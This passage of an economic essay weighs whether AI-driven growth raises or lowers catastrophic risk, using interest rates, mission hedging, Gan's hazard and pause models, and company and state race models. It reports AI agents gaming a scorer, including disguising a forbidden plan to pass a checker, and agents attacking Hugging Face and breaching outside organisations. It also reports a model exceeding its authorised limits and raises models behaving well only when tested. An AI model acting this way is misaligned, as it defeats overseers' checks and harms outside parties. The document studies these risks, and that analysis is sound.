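Financial markets might reveal a link that output doesn't yet show, because investors act on what they expect. If they expected AI to transform the economy within a few decades, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, should already be high. In the standard model it is roughly

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

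where γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growth and the risk of extinction both raise the rate because, as Chow and colleagues argue, both give people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more.

For example, let impatience be 1 percent a year and γ be 1.5. With 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 4 percent. If everyone expects 10 percent growth, the rate is 16 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth and a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, the rate is 9 percent.

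When Chow and colleagues first made this argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They thought this meant either that markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or that it would come much sooner than markets expected.

Low interest rates could have other explanations. People who fear extinction may still not borrow heavily and spend the money, because they would be ruined if the world survived. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor.

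A more serious problem is that the benefits of AI may be very unequal. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Shares have to return over 20 percentage points more than safe assets, compared with 6 today. This could happen if AI replaces most workers, so that the gains go to shareholders and everyone else wants safe savings. Yet an earlier model by Maresca (2025) implies that rates would rise well before transformative AI arrives, as people compete to own wealth when it comes. AI could therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending on who gains from it and what they do beforehand.

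### What happened to bond yields when new models came out

In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the theory by looking at how government bond yields changed around the release of major AI models. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a release, yields should move. In their first sample, 15 releases from five companies in 2023 and 2024, long-term yields fell, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points. Under the formula above, yields would fall by 0.1 points if investors expected annual growth to be about 0.07 points lower, or the annual chance of extinction to be 0.1 points lower.

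*Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the study, drew those conclusions, separately or together. The conclusion of a later version, quoted by himaginary (2025) in *市場は転換的なAIを信じているのか?*, added greater uncertainty about future consumption as another possible cause.

The larger study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 releases from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fall around releases and stay lower for weeks, but the falls are concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. This makes it harder to believe that yields fall because investors expect less growth, since they would hardly expect less growth because AI was advancing faster than they had thought. Andrews and Farboodi now suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously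 after all.

Greater uncertainty or Maresca's unequal gains could explain the pattern. The asset manager PIMCO adds that faster growth would improve government finances, which could make government bonds more attractive and lower their yields. AI may also not have been the cause. *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom* reports that yields began to fall before the release dates in the first sample. News of the releases might have leaked, or something else might have been moving the market. Thirty dates is a small sample when inflation reports and central bank decisions affect yields all the time.

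The rise in ten-year yields over the past year is just as ambiguous. Many people attribute it to AI spending, since companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings. The National Memo suggests instead that investors probably expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Even if AI is responsible, heavy borrowing shows only that companies are building, not whether AI will transform or destroy the economy.

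### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most when one's cause is most urgent. A climate charity might own oil shares so that it has more money if the world burns more oil than expected. A donor worried about AI might buy shares in AI companies for the same reason. This works only if the shares rise when AI progress is fast, so it is a practical test of how closely AI and the economy move together.

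Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a donor's dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary fund turns $100 into $110 either way, while AI shares turn it into $140 if progress is fast and $70 if it is slow. AI shares earn less on average but do more good, with a score of 350 (140 × 2 + 70) compared with 330 (110 × 2 + 110) for the ordinary fund. If the correlation between the shares and AI progress is 0.2 instead of perfect, the score for AI shares drops to 322 and the ordinary fund is better. With these numbers, AI shares do more good than the ordinary fund only if the correlation is above 0.43.

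Michael Dickens, who has written about how charitable donors should invest, estimated that a simple hedge would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. Between 2008 and 2021, an index of chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. With so few years of data, neither figure can be distinguished from zero.

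Dickens also estimated how much AI progress varies from year to year, because hedging something that hardly changes is pointless. He estimated the standard deviation from three proxies: forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive (as low as 4 percent), test scores (about 15 percent), and the revenues of whole industries (up to 20 percent). At a standard deviation of 10 percent, hedging beat an ordinary global portfolio only if the correlation reached 0.5. Below 10 percent, no plausible correlation was high enough.

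He mostly advises against the hedge and is 70 percent confident that AI safety donors should not use it. A diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money would usually earn enough extra to do more good than the hedge, even if AI advances quickly. Buying shares in AI companies might also help them move faster. However, his data end before ChatGPT, and AI now matters much more to the large technology companies, so the correlation may have risen.

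Even a perfect correlation would not protect anyone from extinction, because no asset pays out afterwards. For the hedge to work, the shares have to rise early enough for the donor to sell them and spend the money on safety. If AI seems harmless until shortly before a takeover, the shares will rise too late or not at all.

### How strong the link is

Economic growth and AI progress are weakly linked now, but the link could become very strong. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of succeeding, and other factors typically move average growth over a decade by about 1 percentage point up or down. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025. If AI success adds only that much, its correlation with growth is about 0.15. If it adds 5 percentage points, the correlation is about 0.93.

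Whether growth is 2 or 4 percent is therefore very weak evidence about the danger from AI, because ordinary booms and slumps can easily explain the difference. Sustained growth of 10 percent in a rich country would be strong evidence, since almost nothing except AI could plausibly cause it. The growth beta of AI risk comes almost entirely from futures in which AI does much of the economy's work. Anyone who doubts that such futures are likely, or expects a catastrophe before AI has spread through the economy, should expect a much weaker association between growth and AI risk.

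Productivity data could change this estimate soonest. If output per hour began to rise faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, and the gap kept widening, growth from using AI would have begun. AI revenues approaching Brown's $2 trillion would also be evidence of this, as would rapid growth that continued after data centre construction levelled off.

A slump in AI investment would test the link in the other direction. CBS News reported that economists expect the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 midterm elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. Capital Economics estimates that a 10 percent annual fall in AI spending would reduce growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. If AI progress slowed sharply while the rest of the economy kept growing, it would confirm that AI progress depends much more on investment in computing power than on general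 prosperity.

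## Whether safety research keeps pace when AI research succeeds

Successful AI research produces systems that could do more harm, but it also gives safety researchers better models to study and better tools for studying them. If the danger grows faster than the protection, AI risk rises as AI improves. If the protection grows faster, the most dangerous period should pass, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect for technology in general.

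Yudkowsky expected safety research to fall behind AI research because he thought an unusually large share of its steps had to be done in order. He wrote before anyone had a capable model to experiment on. Economists have since modeled whether safety research keeps pace, and AI companies have published some evidence on whether it is doing so.

### Danger and protection in one formula

Gan's model follows one AI company from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. Its safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard rate:

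hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the risk per month, and step hazard is the risk per unit of capability gained. Both grow as the system improves. Knowledge (S) reduces both by the same proportion. For example, adding 0.69 to S halves them.

As in Gan's comparison with a climb, slowing down adds only state hazard. Suppose a stretch of progress takes four months, with a state hazard of 0.1 a month and a total step hazard of 0.4. The cumulative risk is 0.8. Halving the speed raises it to 1.2, so safety research in the extra four months would have to remove at least a third of the danger to offset the increase. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so four months remove about 29 percent. Slowing down would therefore increase the risk on this stretch, but it could still reduce the overall risk because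 the knowledge also protects every later stretch.

If the company carries on as usual in this scenario, safety research falls far behind the growing hazard. Before counting any safety knowledge, the hazard rate rises about 1,200-fold over 18 months. Safety research divides that increase by only 4.7, so the actual hazard rate still rises about 255-fold. At the final hazard rate, a catastrophe would have a 70 percent chance of happening within a month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

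This result depends heavily on how the basic scenario models safety research. Growing computing power and better AI make capability research 28 times faster over the 18 months, but they don't speed up safety research, which depends on its *share* of computing power rather than the amount. Gan also assumes sharply diminishing returns to safety research, so giving it all the company's computing power, 20 times the usual share, makes it only 2.7 times as fast. In this scenario, Gan therefore assumes that safety research will not keep pace and examines what a regulator could do about it.

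### A year of learning first

The regulator in Gan's model wants to promise that the hazard rate for the whole industry will never exceed about 5 percent a month. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

Gan proposes a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For a year, the company stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. In the strictest version, all the rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

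| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As in the scenario | 75% | None |
| Full speed | 0.69 of that | About 88% | None |
| Learn for a year, spare computing power to safety | 0.69 of that | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for a year, spare computing power to safety | As in the scenario | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, some computing power to customers | As in the scenario | 8% | 4.1% |

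In his abstract, Gan compares the 8 percent in the third row with the 75 percent in the first, but the two figures assume different productivities. 0.69 is the lowest productivity at which this policy can keep both promises. The 88 percent for full speed at that same low productivity is a rough calculation from his formulas, so the policy does somewhat better than his comparison suggests.

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the scenario, no policy can reduce the final system's state hazard to the permitted level in time. Without protection, that hazard is 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the scenario's productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes just under three months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay, which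 is just long enough at 0.57 times that productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether some other policy would work.

If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing down would raise the chance of catastrophe. Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous system. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points. Waiting with the first system is not very dangerous, and the company would have more computing power when it resumed, so it would pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit.

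### Where the 75 percent comes from

Gan took the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. In its worked example, the 75 percent chance of an AI takeover falls to about 40 percent if independent assessors limit the risk each company may take. The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard it will be to make AI safe.

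Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the same two figures, by treating the safer case as a one-year pause and calculating how much research would have to achieve in that year to bring 75 percent down to 40. The resulting 8.3 percent a month is based on someone's judgment that a slowdown would help a good deal, so it can't also be evidence that a slowdown would help.

Some of the results depend less on these judgments. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the permitted hazard in proportion, and the minimum productivities stayed the same because they depend on the ratio between the final hazard and the permitted hazard. But if a regulator kept the permitted hazard at 5 percent a month in a less dangerous world, safety research would not need to be as productive.

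The hazard ceiling in Gan's policy is also very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for the full 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The chance under his policy is much lower only because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

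### Better models and knowledge that fades

Amodei claims that researchers learn more from capable models. Gan tests this by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as the AI improves, then asks when a company should take a 12-month pause for safety work.

| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
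|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Even a tripling of productivity doesn't justify delaying a pause if what researchers learn early remains useful, because that knowledge reduces risk throughout later AI development. Delaying helps only if early lessons also stop applying to stronger systems, and then by just 3 percentage points compared with pausing immediately.

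The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety work. Its disagreement with Gan is smaller than it looks, because his month 0, when AI can already do all of a software engineer's work, is late by present standards. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 doesn't apply to a pause at month 0.

The last two rows of the table suggest that how long safety knowledge stays useful may matter more than how fast researchers acquire it. If half of it becomes obsolete, the chance of catastrophe roughly doubles, whatever happens to productivity. A method that stops one model from deceiving its users is worth much less if the next model needs a different method.

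### More safety research without slower progress

A company could also get computing power for extra safety research by serving fewer customers, which would leave the pace of AI progress unchanged. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the computing power from capability research.

In his main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the split stayed constant, that would raise safety's share of computing power from 5 to nearly 15 percent. Using more of the freed computing power early works better, and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 14 percent. Letting the company also cut capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

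A unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers, since slower progress also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays the finished AI, and so delays when the company can turn its research computers over to customers. Gan finds that the company gives up less by taking computing power from customers if they could use more than about 64 percent of it once development ends. The answer depends on how the company initially divides its computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers. With a split like that, Gan finds that the company gives up less by taking computing power from capability research.

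Under this approach, customers give up only about 0.4 percent of five years of services, far less than they would with a long period of learning first. However, it leaves about an even chance of catastrophe. In this scenario, a company can roughly halve the cumulative risk without slowing down, but getting it below 10 percent takes months of delay.

In practice, some of the extra safety research would also advance capability. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish everything they do with computing power reserved for safety. A company that secretly used that computing power for capability research would then pay for all of the research and share the results with its competitors.

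### Speed limits when nobody knows the danger

Gan's regulator knows how dangerous each level of AI is and is unsure only about the research. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People can learn which it is by waiting or by expanding its use, but they can't undo an expansion.

Suppose the next level of AI has an even chance of being worth +10 or −20 to society. Introducing it now is worth −5 on average. If a year of study would show which it is, society could wait and introduce it only if it is good, which would be worth +5 on average, minus any loss from the delay. If only large-scale use would reveal the answer, society would learn nothing by waiting.

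The company in this model may know more than the regulator, and it gives less weight to harm, relative to gain, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may advance in each period and is adjusted as evidence comes in. If the company goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and a more cautious society would want it to slow down too. The regulator therefore only has to stop it from going too fast. They also show that this is the only such policy the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

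The theorem doesn't determine how tight the limit should be for AI, and good news would loosen it. When Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety research, they let a bad technology become good over time, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology grows in scale. This assumption excludes the possibility that stronger AI makes AI easier to fix, so their argument for speed limits doesn't settle whether it does.

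### AI agents that do safety research

The best evidence for the hopeful possibility is an August 2026 experiment by researchers connected with Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful).

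Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

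For all ten behaviours, the top method improved the model on a further test the agents did not know about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The behaviours became less common but did not disappear. In some sycophancy runs, for example, the agents closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, starting the agents from a human idea did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

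These results weaken the argument that safety research is too serial to benefit from more resources. Many agents tried different methods at once, and a richer AI industry could afford to run many more agents. The study also depended on progress in AI capabilities, since the agents were advanced AI systems.

Another test offers some evidence on whether each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But the early version had already received some safety training, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. An AI might do much worse at correcting one far more capable than itself.

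### Failures that nobody has a test for

The agents succeeded at problems where results could be scored. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous behaviour has no test, because it is new or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so one experiment would take days instead of half an hour. They worry that safety may therefore improve more slowly than capability, because it is easier to tell what improves capability.

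The size of that effect depends on how much of each kind of research AI can take over. If AI does 90 percent of capability research ten times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work takes 19 percent of its original time. If the same AI, with the same speedup, can do only half of safety research because people have to judge the other half, that work takes 55 percent of its original time. Capability research then becomes more than five times as fast, while safety research becomes less than twice as fast.

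Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that checked its work. None of the cheating affected the methods in the main results. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and cheating would be harder to catch in agents that were better at deception.

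The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that dangerous behaviour also occurs outside tests. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after it found out. OpenAI, a leading developer, had built agents capable of a real attack before it could reliably prevent one. Safety research was behind in this case, but a single incident can't show whether it is catching up or falling further behind.

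Researchers can learn from such incidents. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test for automated researchers to work on. The Hugging Face attack could become the eleventh item on Chen and colleagues' list. This works for failures that people survive, but nobody will be able to write the test if the first example of some behaviour is an irreversible takeover.

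Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives an idea of how much safety already depends on AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents work on the company's main internal research platform at any time, and an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. In August the monitor blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 to people. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless. Still, people couldn't supervise work on this scale without AI, and they now have to trust the AI that supervises it.

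### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but it doesn't run any measured area entirely by itself.

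According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. One set of Claude models then looked into how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how much of it was automated. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to be explained by small rating errors, but an outside check would make the figure more credible, because Anthropic used its own models to assess how much of its work they do.

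The index measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. It could be lower if people spend the time they save on checking Claude's work, or if the bottleneck is waiting for computers to finish training. Anthropic accepts that public tests of AI ability can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development either. Its *When AI builds itself* describes one such test, in which AI systems have to reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later.

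Safety research gets a small part of the benefit. In one week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, close to what Gan assumes. For research done by AI agents, the share was about 12 percent, so Anthropic's automated research seems somewhat more focused on safety than the rest of its research. Raj relays Anthropic's caution that safety work often needs less computing power than training large models, so these percentages may understate the safety effort.

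Many people in the industry want at least the ability to slow down. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The signers know the technology well, but because they chose to sign, we can't infer from the letter what share of AI researchers would prefer slower progress. Some signers might also want the ability to slow AI research without thinking it should be slowed now.

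### Measuring what a month of safety research achieves

The most useful missing number is how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan shows the value of better evidence about it. A regulator who can be sure only that the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 of the scenario's value has to impose a policy under which customers lose 13 percent of five years of services. If evidence raised that minimum to 1, the smallest loss under a policy of the same kind would be 4.1 percent.

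As a proxy for the chance of an AI takeover, which nobody can measure directly, researchers could measure, for example, how often each new model takes serious unauthorised actions during long tasks. Suppose that without safety work this rate would double with every generation, and that a new generation arrives every four months. Safety research would have to remove about 16 percent of the problem each month to keep the rate from rising. At the 8.3 percent in Gan's scenario, the rate would grow by about 40 percent per generation.

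Researchers would also need to know how well old methods work on new models. They could apply one generation's safety training to the next unchanged and measure how much of the improvement remains. Chen and colleagues propose a similar exercise for finding new problems, in which an AI learns from past generations to predict the next one's faults. If old methods kept working, and each month of research removed more danger as models improved, that would be good evidence that AI progress helps safety more than it hurts. If researchers had to start again with every model, Yudkowsky's pessimism would seem much more justified.

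A model's rate of bad behaviour in tests could fall even if the model had become more dangerous, because it might have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

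## Whether richer societies pay for safety when companies and states compete

The wealth from growth lowers the risk only if someone uses it to buy safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a single planner buys safety for the whole world, but Shulman objected that no such planner exists. In AI, the possible buyers are a few rival companies and the governments that might regulate them.

### Who pays for caution and who benefits

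Suppose two AI companies are each worth $200 billion and a catastrophe would destroy both. Either can delay its next model by six months to make it safer, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, a benefit worth $2 billion to each company. A company that delays alone loses $3 billion in sales, of which $2.5 billion goes to its rival. If both delay, each loses only $0.5 billion because neither takes sales from the other. The table shows what one company gains or loses, in billions of dollars, compared with neither delaying.

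| | Rival does not delay | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not delay | 0 | +4.5 |
| Company delays | −1 | +3.5 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $1 billion better off if it doesn't delay. So neither company delays, although each would gain $3.5 billion if both did.

Most of the benefit of a delay goes to people outside the companies. If each of the world's 8 billion people valued the lower risk at $10,000, a tenth of the American figure in Jones's calculation, one company's delay would be worth $80 trillion to them. The company counts $2 billion in benefit, which is 1/40,000 of that amount.

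A boom that doubled every dollar figure in the table would not change either company's decision. The wealth effect works for people because another dollar matters less to them as they get richer, but a company that maximises profit values its second hundred billion dollars as much as its first. Greater wealth is therefore more likely to improve safety through voters and governments than through the companies' own choices.

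### How the number of companies changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first but leaves less for reducing the chance of doom. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

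When enough companies compete, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. For example, if winning is worth 100 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −300, and AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one, then building AGI has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. But if a rival builds it, the company faces the same risk with no chance of winning, so its expected value is −90. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda said that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

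In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. If the number of companies is below the critical number, so that AGI is still worth building, the extra resources also make it safer, but above that number they make it more dangerous. Growth that enriches AI companies could therefore help in a concentrated industry and do harm in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors don't claim to know which describes the industry today.

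They also find that when a company can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could have the same effect, and limits on resources or mergers between companies can help in some conditions. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to cut corners.

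### What a common rule would change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three competing companies into his 18-month scenario. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each month it gains on its rivals improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Under a "common rule", every company devotes the same share of its computing power to capability research, and that share is chosen to maximise their joint profits.

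| Case | Development period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three race, but arriving first matters half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three companies slows to the common rule's pace, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. The reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the full rule achieves.

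In Gan's model, companies race as fast as before if growth doubles both the winner's prize and what the losers keep, but they race faster if more of the industry's value goes to the winner. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at the speed in the scenario, so his results can't show how competitive the industry really is.

Gan's companies would accept almost six years of development purely for profit. They receive their payoff at the end and lose only 0.25 percent of it for each month of delay. Waiting costs the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) much more, because they earn more as their AI improves. Suppose their profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both go only as fast as safety allows. Going slowly together is then more profitable only if racing carries a hazard of disaster above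 10 percent a year. At 9 percent, the companies would race even if they trusted each other completely, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. How much companies would slow down if they could agree therefore depends on how much current income they would lose.

Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can't be an equilibrium when the danger is high enough, even without an agreement. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Each company suffers the same loss whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when the company compares going first with going second. This holds if the chance of catastrophe is the same either way. If a company's own speed adds to the danger, as in Gan's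 model, part of the deterrent remains.

Restraint also depends on how much rivals can see of each other's work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that can hide new capabilities until release has more to gain from abandoning restraint, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log and publish how they use their computing power. They warn that basic reporting wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

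Some writers doubt that the prize for being first is very large. A Lawfare article argues that AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new methods, and that few AI products become more useful as more people use them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate that freely available models are a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even cause delay, because a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. But companies race for the prize they expect, and a company raising money has reasons to expect a large one. 72news.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of an Axios report, says that plans to sell shares to the public are pushing OpenAI and Anthropic to release products faster.

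### Rival states

Governments could impose a common rule on companies, but governments compete too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China. A country that starts a race may lose it. The race may cause a war, for example because AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis or makes one side fear for its nuclear deterrent. And rushing may leave nobody in control of the AI.

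Rendall and his co-authors think growth could make war either more or less likely. Greater wealth might ease tensions, make countries more liberal, and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. But students of international relations since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power. These claims are compatible, because the first is about the level of wealth and the second is about differences in its growth. If one of two equal economies grows at 10 percent a year and the other at 3, the first is nearly twice as large after a decade. If AI brings a boom to one country before another, it could therefore make both richer and still make war more likely.

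Rivalry also weakens the wealth effect. A government that cares about being stronger than its rival gains nothing when both double their income. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently trying to reach superintelligence first. They attribute much of the talk of a race to American technology companies, and fear that such talk could start one. They also discuss Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States should race to get ahead and then use some of its months of lead to work on safety. This resembles his case for growth, in which a society gets richer and then spends some of its wealth on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack first, and that the American government has shown little interest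 in using a lead that way.

### What companies spend on safety

If the wealth effect holds, safety's share of spending should rise as AI companies get richer. Nobody has published figures over enough time to test this. The best single figure is still the 6 percent of research computing power that Anthropic spent on safety, but it covers one week at one company, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

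Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research in 2025. If the 2026 safety share of six percent also applied in 2025, about $250 million of that would have gone to safety. The company doesn't list safety separately in its accounts.

Staff counts give a similar impression. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compares investment in safety jobs to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. There was no common definition of safety work across the four companies, and the total workforce includes people who do no research. If only a third of employees were researchers, safety staff would be about 10 percent of them. These figures show that capability research gets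 several times more resources than safety research, but not whether the gap is closing.

Investors put money into companies that promise safety. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised $8 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). But the company also intends to build superintelligence, so its investors may be paying mainly for the chance to own the technology.

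### Pledges and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main promise of restraint, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The race models predict this. Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly at the time, so greater wealth did not prevent the change.

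By the autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, announced in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more training after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, was in addition to these pauses.

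The companies gave something up by pausing, but the pauses were short. In Gan's scenario, a six-week delay by one of three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 74 percent, if its rivals did not react. The same delay by all three would lower it to about 72 percent. These are rough calculations from the value he puts on a month of slower research.

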